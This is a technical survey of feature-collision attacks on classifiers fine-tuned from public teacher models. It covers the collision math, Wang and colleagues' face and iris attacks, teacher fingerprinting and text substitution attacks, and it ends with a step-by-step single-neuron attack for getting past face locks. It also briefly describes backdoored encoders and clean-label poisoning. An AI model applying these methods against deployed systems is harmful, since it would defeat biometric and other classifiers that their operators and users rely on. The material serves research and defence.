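# Feature-collision attacks on fine-tuned models

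## Teachers, students and why equal features give equal classes

A feature-collision attack makes two different inputs produce identical or nearly identical values inside a neural network, so a classifier built on that network tends to give both inputs the same class. The attack targets classifiers that developers made by adapting a model somebody else had trained. The original model is called the teacher, and the adapted one is called the student. Popular teachers are public, so an attacker can examine most of a student's inner workings without ever seeing the student.

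A neural network for images is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers (its weights), applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Each number in these lists is the value of one neuron. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of example images. Starting from random weights, this takes a lot of computation and many labelled images. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of InceptionV3, a 48-layer image model from Google, which took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors with about 1.28 million labelled images. Few developers have that hardware, and even fewer have that many labelled images.

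A network trained on one task can be reused for another, because much of what it learns is not specific to the original task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, observed that the first layer of networks trained on photographs nearly always learns to detect oriented edges and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset, and that only later layers become specific to the task. They also found that layers taken from a distant task can still work better than random ones. Adapting a trained network to a new task is called transfer learning, and it was already common by 2016. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, searched 16,167 machine-learning projects active on GitHub that year and found that 2,220 used at least one of five well-known pre-trained image models.

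### How a student is built

The developer copies the teacher's layers and weights, then replaces the last layer, whose outputs stand for the teacher's own classes, with a new layer that has one output for each class of the new task. This new layer is called the head. The remaining copied layers are called the feature extractor, or encoder, and the list of neuron values they produce for an input is that input's feature vector. In *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, the official tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, Chilamkurthy (2017) takes a network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, replaces its last layer with one that has two outputs, and trains it to tell ants from bees with about 120 pictures of each.

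The next step depends on how many copied layers the developer freezes, which means keeping their weights fixed while the student trains. Wang and colleagues distinguish three procedures. The developer may freeze every copied layer and train only the head, or freeze only the earlier layers and train the later ones together with the head. In full fine-tuning, the developer freezes nothing and uses the teacher's weights only as a starting point. The choice mattered a good deal on the four tasks that Wang and colleagues tried, but it hardly matters in the ants-and-bees tutorial, where training everything reaches 96.1% accuracy on held-out pictures and training the head alone reaches 94.8%, a gap of two pictures.

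| Student's task | Head alone | Later layers and head | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 65 faces | 98.55% | 98.00% | 75.85% |
| Recognising irises | 88.27% | 88.22% | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs | 62.51% | 96.16% | 94.39% |
| Flowers | 43.63% | 92.45% | 95.59% |

The face student had a teacher that already recognised faces, so its features suited the new task without retraining. The flower and traffic-sign students had teachers trained on general photographs and gained from retraining. The amount of data also matters. When the researchers cut the face student's training set from 90 to 50 images per person, training the head alone still gave 97.69% accuracy, but unfreezing two more layers reduced accuracy to 19.1%. A developer with little data may therefore have to use a frozen encoder, which exposes the student most.

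Developers still freeze teachers, even very large ones. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present a family of image encoders from Meta designed to work well frozen, the largest with seven billion parameters. They report state-of-the-art object detection and image segmentation with the encoder's weights unchanged. In one experiment, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) kept the seven-billion-parameter version frozen and trained only a head of about 2.1 million parameters on its 4,096 output features.

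### Logits and softmax

The simplest head is a single linear layer. For a feature vector h it computes one score per class, the logit:

z_j = w_j · h + b_j

Here w_j is a list of weights belonging to class j, b_j is a constant (the bias), and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which the student reports as probabilities:

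p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_c)), for c classes

The student outputs the class with the highest probability. Because the exponential function is increasing and softmax divides by the same sum for every class, this is always the class with the largest logit. For example, with two classes and logits of 6 and 2, the probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8%. Softmax therefore affects the student's apparent confidence but not its choice of class, so the argument below can use logits alone.

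### What the attacker knows

The attacker is usually assumed to have the teacher's architecture and all its weights, but little or no access to the student. Wang and colleagues let their attacker know which teacher the student came from and which layers stayed frozen, arguing that the tutorials of commercial services publish such details. They withhold the student's weights and training data, and allow perhaps one query, which delivers the attack. They add that keeping the teacher private would help less than one might hope, since an attacker could pose as a customer who wants to build a student.

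Later work assumes the attacker knows even less. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has downloaded a public encoder but does not know the student's task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) makes the same assumption and also describes the developer, who has no control over how the encoder was trained and no direct knowledge of it, but has complete control over fine-tuning, including the structure of whatever is added on top.

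An attacker who does not know the teacher can sometimes identify it from the student's outputs. If an input's features are all zero, the term w_j · h vanishes and the student's scores are just its biases, which tend to be nearly equal. Wang and colleagues made images that each gave all-zero features on one candidate teacher, fed them to seven students and measured how unequal the outputs were using the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1. The coefficient was at most 0.058 when the image matched the student's teacher and above 0.44 when it did not. The test works only if the student's developer trained the head alone, so a failure means that either the teacher is not among the candidates or the developer retrained some of its layers.

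An attacker with full access to a classifier usually fools it by altering an image until it crosses the boundary between two of the classifier's classes. When Wang and colleagues did this to the teachers and passed the altered images to the students, fewer than 0.3% caused an error. The student has its own head and its own class boundaries but shares the teacher's features, so an attack prepared on the teacher has to work through those features.

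### The argument for exact collisions

Write f for the frozen layers, from the input up to the last frozen one, and g for everything after them: any retrained layers, the head and the softmax. The student is then the composition of the two,

S(x) = g(f(x)).

Suppose an altered image x' has the same feature vector as the reference image x_r, whose features the attacker copies, so that f(x') = f(x_r). Then g(f(x')) = g(f(x_r)), so S(x') = S(x_r). This holds for any function g of the features. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so two inputs that produce the same output at one layer also produce the same output at every later layer.

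Inputs x' and x_r get the same logits and probabilities, as well as the same class. A student that refuses to answer below some level of confidence will therefore accept x' whenever it accepts x_r, and one with an extra "none of these" class will reject both or neither. Developers cannot separate the two inputs by changing the head, for example by training it on more data or making it deeper, because it receives identical features for both. They would have to change f, or give the later layers some information that does not pass through f.

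The argument holds only if no connection bypasses the layer where the features collide. Networks such as ResNet50 contain shortcuts that carry values past several layers, so two inputs that match at one of the skipped layers could still differ in the values the shortcut carries. Wang and colleagues point out that these networks consist of blocks, each of which takes its input only from the previous block, so the argument holds at the boundaries between blocks. A collision at any layer before the last frozen one also suffices, because the frozen layers after it then produce equal outputs.

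The altered image receives the class that the student gives to the reference image, even if that class is wrong. If a face-recognition student misclassifies a photograph of Alice as Bob, an image with the same features as that photograph will also be classified as Bob. This is a failure for an attacker who wants the class "Alice", because a targeted attack succeeds only if the student outputs the class the attacker chose, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Success rates depend on how such cases are counted. Lei and colleagues count a success when the student gives the altered image the same label as the reference image, so a reference image that the student misclassifies does not lower their figures.

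### Near-collisions with a linear head

An attacker who is allowed to change an image only slightly will rarely match a feature vector exactly. For a linear head, one can calculate precisely how close a match is needed to get the same class.

Let h_t be the feature vector of a reference image that the student puts in class t. For every other class j, define the score margin as the lead of class t over class j:

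m_j = z_t(h_t) − z_j(h_t) > 0

Take another feature vector h' = h_t + d, where d is the error in the attacker's copy. The logits are linear in the features, so the lead of class t at h' is

z_t(h') − z_j(h') = m_j + (w_t − w_j) · d.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the last term cannot fall below −‖w_t − w_j‖ ‖d‖, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The lead therefore stays positive as long as ‖d‖ < m_j / ‖w_t − w_j‖. Class t wins if this holds against every rival, that is, if

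‖h' − h_t‖ < r, where r is the minimum over j of m_j / ‖w_t − w_j‖.

Any feature vector less than r from the reference features gets class t, so r is the safe radius for the attacker. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the same expression as the length of the shortest step that takes a point across the nearest boundary of a linear classifier.

For example, a student with two features, two classes and no biases might have weights w_1 = (2, 0) and w_2 = (0, 2). If the reference image has features h_t = (3, 1), its logits are 6 and 2, so it belongs to class 1 with a margin of 4. The difference w_1 − w_2 = (2, −2) has length 2.83, so the safe radius is 4 / 2.83, or about 1.41. The attacker starts from an image with features (1, 3), whose logits of 2 and 6 put it in class 2. Suppose that altering the image moves its features to (2.4, 1.5). These don't match h_t exactly,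 but their distance from it is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.78, which is well inside the radius. The new logits are 4.8 and 3.0, so the student assigns class 1 a probability of 86%.

No radius larger than r guarantees the same class. In the example, the point (2, 2) lies exactly r from h_t, and the two classes tie there. In other directions the region of class 1 extends much further. The point (6, 1), for instance, is 3 units from h_t and scores 12 for class 1 against 2 for the other class. Landing inside the radius is therefore enough for the attacker, but often isn't necessary. A reference image that the student classifies with a wide margin over every rival class has a large radius, so it is easier to imitate than a borderline one. Adding classes to a student without changing the existing weights can only shrink the radius or leave it unchanged, because the minimum is then taken over more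 rivals.

The attacker cannot calculate r, however, because the margins and the weights w_j belong to the student. In Lei and colleagues' formulation, the attacker aims to bring the features of the altered image within a small distance η of the reference features, but whether a given η is small enough depends on a head that the attacker has never seen. In practice, the attacker makes the distance as small as the permitted change to the image allows and finds out afterwards whether it was small enough.

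The argument for exact collisions also holds for heads with several layers, but the distance bound must be adjusted. The chest X-ray head has two linear layers, with a non-linear function before the first and rescaling steps at two points, and a student with retrained later layers is more complicated still. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the region belonging to a class then no longer has flat sides, and their method uses repeated linear approximation, which is not guaranteed to find the shortest step. If the lead of class t over class j can change by at most L_j per unit of distance in feature space, a weaker bound holds, with m_j / L_j in place of m_j / ‖w_t − w_j‖. A steep head has a large L_j, so the copy may need to be very close.

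### What the argument leaves open

Collisions must exist, but nothing so far shows that an attacker can produce one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 2 to the power 1,204,224 different images. A feature vector of 2,048 numbers, stored with 32 bits each, can take at most 2 to the power 65,536 values. Enormous numbers of images must therefore share a feature vector. But almost all of those images are noise, and we can't tell from counting whether a particular photograph has a close neighbour whose features match those of another particular photograph.

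Theoretical work on collisions has begun with far simpler networks, single layers whose inputs are made up of plus and minus ones. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) calculates how many colliding pairs there are for a given degree of overlap between the two inputs, and finds a threshold beyond which the only colliding pairs are identical or almost identical. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) gives a procedure for constructing colliding pairs. It gives the two inputs opposite signs on a fixed block of coordinates, so that they differ by a set amount. It then gives them the same sign on each remaining coordinate, choosing those signs to push all the outputs for both inputs to the same side of zero. These results do not establish what happens in a deep encoder trained on photographs, where the attacker also has to stay close to a chosen image.

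The evidence for such encoders is experimental, and for ordinary ones it favours the attacker. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) changed no pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels, and in 95 of 100 random pairs the network gave the altered image the class of the image whose features it copied. The teacher's training matters, though. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that it was easy to give very different pictures near-identical features in standard networks. In networks trained to withstand small perturbations, they could not get near the reference features without changing the starting image a lot. Whether a small change is enough therefore depends on the encoder, which the algebra takes as given.

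The other gap occurs when the developer retrains some of the reused layers. The attacker computes features with the teacher's f, but the student uses an altered version of it, so two inputs that collide under the teacher's f may have different features under the student's version.

### Five routes to a collision

Researchers have found several attacks, and in all but one the attacker copies the features of a real input. The exception is Rezaei and Liu's *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019), which uses no reference image. The attacker makes an input that drives one neuron of the feature vector to a very high value, expecting some class of the student to give that neuron a large weight. This exploits the linear head more than any collision with a real image. Lei and colleagues train a generator network that produces a perturbation for each image.

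An attacker can also tamper with the teacher, rather than the input, before the developer downloads it. Ji and colleagues alter a few weights so that one chosen input, the trigger, acquires the features of a reference input. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, do the same for any image that carries a chosen patch. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a teacher with a hidden rule for a class that does not exist until a student adds it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, instead plant an image in the student's training set. The image looks like one class but has the features of an input from another, so when the head learns the image's label, it also learns to misclassify that input.

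| Route | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must possess |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbing an input (Wang and colleagues) | The pixels of one image, within a limit | The teacher's weights; one image of the class aimed at |
| Driving a single neuron (Rezaei and Liu) | An input, which may start as a blank image | The teacher's weights; a chance to submit several inputs |
| Training a generator (Lei and colleagues) | Any number of images, each with its own perturbation | The public encoder; one reference image; a set of images to train on |
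| Modifying the teacher's parameters (Ji and colleagues; Jia and colleagues; *Regula Sub-rosa*) | The teacher's weights, before the developer copies them | A clean teacher; a trigger; one or more examples of the class aimed at; in some versions a larger set of images; a way to get the altered teacher adopted |
| Poisoning the training images (Shafahi and colleagues) | One or more of the student's training images | The teacher's weights; the input to be misclassified; an image of the class it should receive; a way into the training set |

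## Copying the features of a chosen image

The most direct way to produce a collision is to adjust the pixels of an ordinary picture until a network's internal values for it resemble those for a different picture. Sabour and colleagues posted a method for doing this in November 2015, nearly three years before Wang and colleagues used the same idea against student models. Sabour's group wanted to understand what a network's layers represent, not to attack anything.

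The method starts from a source image x_s, which the attacker alters, and a reference image x_r. Write f_K(x) for the neuron values at layer K when the network receives x. The altered image x' is the solution of

minimise ‖f_K(x') − f_K(x_r)‖², subject to |x'_i − x_s,i| < δ for every pixel value i.

A computer solves this in many small steps. At each step, it passes the current image through the network and measures how far its features are from those of the reference. It then works backwards through the layers to find how changing each pixel would affect that distance, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. Training a network uses the same backward calculation, but to change the weights, which stay fixed here. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the method as an altered version of an older attack that worked on the class scores.

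Sabour and colleagues found that 95 of the 100 altered images took the reference's class and none kept the class of its source. On other networks trained on objects or scenes, between 97% and 100% took the reference's class. At the last layer before the class scores, which has 4,096 neurons, a limit of δ = 10 reduced the distance between the two images' features to 12% of its starting value on average, and a limit of 5 reduced it to 32%. At the second convolutional layer, near the input, δ = 10 still left 66% of the distance. The altered images' features also lay among those of natural images. In 71% of the pairs on the main network, the altered image and the reference had the same three nearest neighbours.

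Training on photographs doesn't seem to create this weakness. When Sabour and colleagues gave the same network random orthonormal weights, the distance at the last layer again fell to 12%. A simple linear account doesn't explain the weakness either. When they replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the source image and optimised against that, the distance for the resulting images never fell below 80% of the original. The architecture may therefore be partly responsible, although the robust networks of Engstrom and colleagues show that suitable training can remove much of the problem.

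The method had limits even on these networks. With hand-drawn characters and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow such large changes that traces of the reference became visible. The copies were also specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the reference's class. An attacker who wants a particular class therefore needs the features of the right network, which are available when the student is built on a public teacher.

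### The attack on students

Wang and colleagues choose K to be the last layer that the student's developer froze, and compute everything on the teacher:

minimise D(f_K(x'), f_K(x_r)), subject to d(x', x_s) < P.

D is the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors, d measures how much the image has changed, and P is the perturbation budget. This calculation does not use the student model.

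For d, Wang and colleagues use structural dissimilarity, or DSSIM, a measure that follows human judgements of image quality more closely than a sum of pixel differences does. It derives from a similarity score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images x and y:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + C_1) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C_1)] · [(2σ_x σ_y + C_2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C_2)] · [(σ_xy + C_3) / (σ_x σ_y + C_3)]

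DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2

Here μ is the mean pixel intensity, σ its standard deviation, σ_xy the covariance between the two images, and C_1, C_2 and C_3 are constants. DSSIM is 0 for identical images and rises to 1 for perfectly opposed images, such as a picture and its negative. The experiments used a version that repeats the comparison at several resolutions.

The same noise raises DSSIM more in a smooth patch than in a textured one. Suppose the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels to a patch and leaves its mean unchanged. Without the constants, the contrast and structure terms multiply to 2σ² / (2σ² + 25), where σ is the patch's own standard deviation. In a busy patch with σ = 50 this is 0.995, so DSSIM is 0.0025. In a smooth patch with σ = 10 it is 0.889, so DSSIM is 0.056, more than twenty times as much. A limit on DSSIM therefore pushes the changes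 towards textured areas, where people are less likely to notice them. In *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, an earlier poster on the face experiment, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the changes gathered in the hair and along the edges of faces. When they limited the Euclidean size of the change instead, at a similar success rate, they saw "tattoo-like patterns" on the skin.

A hard limit is awkward for a method that moves in small steps, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

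minimise D(f_K(x'), f_K(x_r)) + λ · (max(d(x', x_s) − P, 0))²

While the change to the image stays within the limit P, the second term is zero and the loss is just the feature distance. Above P, the penalty grows with the square of the excess, and a large coefficient λ keeps the change from going far over the limit. The attack also expresses each pixel through tanh, whose output is always between −1 and 1, so every solution is a valid image. The optimiser runs for 2,000 steps, which took about two minutes per pair of images on one graphics card of the time.

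An untargeted attack has no single class to aim for, but it still needs a direction in which to push the features. Wang and colleagues take a reference image from each of five classes, run the targeted attack towards each image, and keep the result whose features came closest to those of its reference. The student model's wrong prediction need not be one of those five classes.

### Faces and irises

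The main test used a student that recognises 65 well-known people. Its teacher, VGG-Face, has 16 layers and was trained to recognise 2,622 people from 2.6 million images. Wang and colleagues removed anyone in the teacher's classes from the student's task, then froze 15 layers and trained a new head. For a second test, they built a student from VGG16, a general image model, to recognise 1,000 people by their irises, again freezing 15 layers.

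For each student, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of source and reference images that the student had not trained on. Random pairing made the task hard because the two faces often differed in sex, skin tone, hair colour or lighting, whereas a real attacker could pick a source that already resembled the reference. With a budget of 0.003, 92.6% of the altered faces were classified as the reference identity, as were 95.9% of the altered irises with a budget of 0.005. Untargeted attacks succeeded every time on both students. The researchers chose the budgets by eye, judging when the changes became invisible.

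Almost all of this success was due to the frozen features, since the attacker knew nothing about the heads. Few of the copies can have been exact, but under the margin bound a close match was enough.

Wang and colleagues used only images that the student classified correctly, which favours the attacker because every reference image then leads to the intended class. The iris student misclassifies about 12% of its test images, and an attacker who cannot query it cannot tell which ones. If the references were chosen without this check, the targeted rate for irises would probably be somewhat lower.

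### Which layer to copy

An attacker who does not know which layers the developer froze has to guess K, so Wang and colleagues repeated the attack at every layer of the teacher. On both students it worked best at layer 15, the last frozen one. Targeted success on faces stayed above 88% when the attack copied layer 13 or deeper, but fell to about 1% at layer 10 or shallower, roughly the rate from picking one of the other 64 people at random. The iris figures also fell, from 95.9% to below 40%.

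An exact collision at layer 10 would work just as well, but the attacker can't get nearly as close there. Early layers record lines and edges at particular places in the picture, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing it. Sabour and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Under the same pixel limit, two thirds of the distance remained at an early layer and an eighth at a late one. They also got closer to the reference at a layer with 64,896 neurons than at an earlier one with 43,264, so the number of neurons isn't the whole reason.

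The untargeted attack on irises, by contrast, nearly always succeeded, whichever layer Wang and colleagues copied. They traced this to the student's sensitivity to noise, because almost any disturbance made it misidentify the person. The attack's perfect untargeted score is therefore weak evidence for feature copying. The targeted score is much stronger evidence, because random errors would rarely produce one chosen person's identity out of 1,000.

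These results suggest that an attacker who knows nothing about the student's training should start at the deepest layer before the head and move towards the input if that fails. Finding the best layer this way requires extra queries, since the attacker has to test a few images at each depth.

### Attacking the teacher's output instead

Images altered to fool the teacher fooled its students less than 0.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues made these images with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method, then the state of the art. They could test only untargeted success, because teacher and student have different classes. The result held for all four of their tasks, even for the iris student, which was sensitive to noise.

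Feature copying achieved 100% on faces and irises, and the contrast with that result is the best evidence that the features matter, not just that the image was disturbed. An image can cross one of the teacher's class boundaries while its features hardly move. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because attacks that aim to cross a boundary look for the smallest change that does so, whereas feature copying uses as much of its budget as helps. Part of the gap may therefore come from the size of the change.

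Later work supports the same explanation with a different attack. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 students from 21 families of public encoders, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning. Their "backbone attack" uses no head, no labels and no reference image. It pushes the features of an image away from where they started, by maximising

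1 − cos(f(x'), f(x)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. This simple attack did better than strong methods that send many queries to the student, and often came close to attacks with full access to it. Arakelyan and colleagues also gave the attacker different amounts of information about how the student was made. Having the encoder's weights alone was about as useful as knowing everything else about the student's training.

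Many of the encoders in that study were trained without class labels, so they lack the classifier that older attacks fool, and their features are the natural thing to attack instead. However, the backbone attack is untargeted, meaning that it moves the image away from its own class without controlling which class it ends up in. To choose the class, the attacker still has to copy features from that class.

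### Finding the teacher

The attack requires the right teacher model. To make the fingerprint images for the zero-feature test described earlier, Wang and colleagues use the same optimisation as in the attack, but replace the reference features with a vector of zeros.

For c classes with probabilities p_1 to p_c, the Gini coefficient of the student's output can be written as

G = (sum of |p_i − p_j| over all ordered pairs i, j) / 2c.

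It is 0 when all classes are equally likely and 1 − 1/c when the student is certain of one class. Most students in this experiment had 17 classes, so their value when certain is 0.941.

Wang and colleagues first tested the idea on seven students by setting the features to zero directly inside the network. The coefficient was below 0.011 for every student. For 100 ordinary images per student, it ranged from 0.648 to 0.999, with a median of 0.941. They then averaged the results from ten fingerprint images for each candidate teacher. They suggest 0.1 as the dividing line because of the wide gap between right and wrong candidates reported earlier. The test also separated two releases of InceptionV3 that have the same architecture but different weights, with values below 0.075 for the right release and above 0.751 for the wrong one.

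This test needs the student's probabilities, but many services return only the name of the winning class. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed a method that uses collisions to identify the teacher from the class name alone. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph and, starting from a plain grey image, makes a second image with nearly the same features under one candidate teacher. The second image doesn't have to look like anything, so there is no perturbation budget. The attacker then submits both images to the student. A student built on that teacher will usually give them the same class, while one built on another teacher will often give them different classes because their features differ. The attacker repeats this with many pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate whose pairs agree most often.

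Chen and colleagues tried this on 126 students, built from seven teachers for six tasks with three different heads each. With 100 pairs per candidate, they named the right teacher every time. Fewer pairs were often enough:

| Pairs per candidate | Queries in total, for seven candidates | Teachers correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.7% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.1% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.2% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% |

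Wang and colleagues' method uses ten images per candidate, so it would need 70 queries for the same seven teachers. In a direct comparison on 42 students with simple heads and visible probabilities, Chen and colleagues' method was competitive once it used more than about ten pairs. Its main advantage is that it works in cases where the other method cannot be used. With either method, an attacker who has to identify the teacher first loses some of the secrecy of a single-query attack, although the same fingerprint images can be reused on any number of students.

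The method typically errs when a student puts all images unlike its training data in one class. Many of the artificial images are of this kind, so pairs can agree for reasons unrelated to the teacher. On one student model built on VGG19 to read handwritten digits, 86% of the pairs made for a different teacher, AlexNet, agreed. When the teacher was not among the candidates, the method correctly gave no answer for 13 of 18 students but named a wrong teacher for the other five. Chen and colleagues added a stricter rule, which ignores the most common class among the agreeing pairs and accepts an answer only if at least seven agreements remain. On the 126 students, every answer that passed this rule was correct, even when the starting images were random noise, though in that case the method gave an answer for only 41 students.

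In their experiments, an image made to match a photograph of an aeroplane at an early layer contained a recognisable aeroplane, while one made to match it at a deep layer looked like abstract noise. Matching at an early layer therefore leaves the image little of the freedom an attacker needs to make it differ from the reference.

Both methods assume that the attacker can download the candidate teachers. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that only requires sending images to each candidate encoder and receiving feature vectors back, as a paying customer might. Without the weights, the attacker can't run the backward calculation and has to estimate its result. To do this, the attacker shifts the image slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, compares the two feature distances, and averages over 100 such directions. For each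 candidate, the attacker makes 50 artificial images that imitate ten photographs, in 100 steps each. This takes a million queries, which Fu and colleagues price at no more than $100. They tested six encoders, including CLIP ViT-L/14, a large and widely used model from OpenAI. The attack identified the hidden encoder in most of the services they built and never named a wrong one.

An attacker can evidently produce collisions without the teacher's weights, so a company that sells access to an encoder cannot prevent them by keeping the weights private. However, Fu and colleagues' images started as random noise and could change without limit. Their fingerprinting test did not require disguising changes to a particular photograph, which is harder.

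### Students built from public tutorials

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the attack would work on students that ordinary developers might build. In 2018 they built students by following the transfer-learning tutorials for three popular tools: Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit (CNTK) and PyTorch. They attacked only their own students, not deployed systems, and informed Google, Microsoft and Facebook of the results before publication.

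Google's tutorial froze the whole teacher by default, and its sample code offered no other option. PyTorch's tutorial allowed either freezing or full fine-tuning. CNTK's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning but had a setting for freezing, which the researchers switched on. They identified each frozen student's teacher from the student's outputs, with Gini coefficients of 0.061, 0.0045 and 0.004, and then ran the targeted attack.

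| Student, with all reused layers frozen | Teacher | Classes | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 65 | 0.003 | 92.6% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 95.9% |
| Flowers, Google Cloud ML tutorial | InceptionV3 | 5 | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Flowers, CNTK tutorial | VGG16 | 102 | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| Ants and bees, PyTorch tutorial | ResNet18 | 2 | 0.001 | 88.0% |

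The rates are hard to compare because the budgets and the numbers of classes differ. When the only classes are ants and bees, for example, any error is also a targeted success. Still, the attack worked on teachers of several designs, including InceptionV3 and ResNet18, whose layers do not form a simple chain. It also worked with budgets as small as a third of the one used for faces.

These high rates come from attacks on frozen students. Targeted attacks succeeded much less often on the traffic-sign student, which had retrained later layers, and almost never on a fully fine-tuned flower student. A fully fine-tuned PyTorch student, however, was nearly as easy to fool as the frozen one, probably because its short training had barely changed the weights. The tutorials date from 2018, so the results apply to the defaults of that time, not to what the same companies recommend today.

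### Text

Developers of text classifiers also reuse public models, but copying features is harder with text. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can't make a similarly small change to a word like "good". Changing letters arbitrarily produces a spelling mistake, and substituting another word may alter the meaning. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, concluded that the optimisation used on images does not carry over to text, and looked for other ways to exploit a known teacher model.

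The first teacher was GloVe, a table that assigns each word a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. The attacker first sends single words to the student and records how strongly each one favours a class. For example, if the word "sources" gives a probability of 0.8 for fake news and 0.2 for real news, its score for "fake" is 0.6. Querying the whole vocabulary of 43,348 words would be conspicuous, so the attacker queries only the most common words and trains a small model to predict the remaining scores from the GloVe lists. With 1,000 queries to a student that kept GloVe frozen, these predictions were 89.3% accurate.

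The attacker then finds the words in a text that count most towards its current class. For each one, the attacker searches its nearest neighbours in GloVe for a word of the same part of speech that favours the desired class, and replaces the original with it. The attack stops when it has replaced a fifth of the words. Pal and Tople report targeted success of 97% on film reviews and 80% on fake news, both with two classes. On newsgroup messages, success fell to 75% with six classes and 41% with twenty. They measure the size of a change by the share of words replaced, and leave finding a better measure to later work.

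The attack uses the teacher to predict word scores and supply plausible substitutes, but it doesn't give one text the features of another. The effect of freezing also differs from the image results. Under the same limits, the attack caused 75.3% of real news to be classified as fake when the student's GloVe lists were frozen, and 89.3% when they had been retrained. For fake news classified as real, the rates were 54.1% and 70.5%. The attack apparently depends more on the student's reliance on individual words than on features the student shares unchanged with the teacher.

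Pal and Tople's attacks are even further from feature copying. They targeted a student built on BERT, a model that processes whole sentences in context. Shortening real news articles made the student label 78% of them fake, and adding certain sentences cut its detection of fake news by 39%. The student had learned to treat length and particular sentences as signs that an article was real or fake. Such associations can come from the teacher or from bias in the student's own training data, so we cannot tell from these results how much BERT contributed.

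## Driving a single neuron when no image of the target exists

To copy the features of a chosen class, an attacker needs a sample from that class. Someone trying to get past a face or voice lock may not have one, and someone who does could just present it to the lock. Rezaei and Liu presented an attack for this situation at ICLR 2020. Their attacker has only the teacher, with no samples from the student's classes, no list of those classes, no weights from the head and no output probabilities. In the basic version, the developer has frozen the whole feature extractor and trained a new linear head on top of it.

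The attacker picks one neuron in the last layer of the feature extractor, the penultimate layer of the student, and makes an input that gives this neuron a very high value a while every other neuron in the layer stays at zero. If the chosen neuron is number i, and w_ji is the weight that class j puts on it, the logit of class j is

z_j = a · w_ji + b_j.

Class j scores higher than class k whenever a · (w_ji − w_ki) is greater than b_k − b_j. The biases are fixed, so once a is large enough, the student predicts the class with the largest weight on neuron i. An ordinary photograph gets its score from moderate values in many neurons, but a linear head only adds up the contributions, so one very large value can produce an equally high score.

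Suppose a student has two classes with equal biases and weights of 0.05 and 0.02 on the chosen neuron. An activation of 1,000 gives logits of 50 and 20, and with a gap of 30, softmax assigns the second class a probability of about one in ten trillion. An activation of 50 gives logits of 2.5 and 1, so the student still predicts the first class, but with only about 82% confidence. Reaching 99% confidence requires a gap of about 4.6, or an activation of about 153. A very high activation therefore matters most when the student rejects inputs below a confidence threshold. It also outweighs the small values in the other neurons, since a real input never sets them all exactly to zero.

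### Making the input

Rezaei and Liu used VGG-Face as their main teacher. Its penultimate layer has 4,096 neurons, so the attacker can make up to 4,096 images, one for each. The procedure for neuron i is as follows:

1. Set the target for neuron i to 1,000 and the target for every other neuron to zero.
2. Start from any image X, for example a blank one.
3. Adjust the pixels in 50,000 small steps to reduce the error between X's features and the target, using the same backward calculation through the teacher as in feature copying.
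4. Submit the finished image to the student. If the student does not accept it, go on to the next neuron.

The error in the third step is

L = γ · (F_i(X) − 1000)² + β · (sum over all other neurons l of ReLU(F_l(X))²),

where F_l(X) is the value of neuron l. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The constants are γ = 1 and β = 0.01, so that the 4,095 neurons the attacker wants to silence do not outweigh the one that matters.

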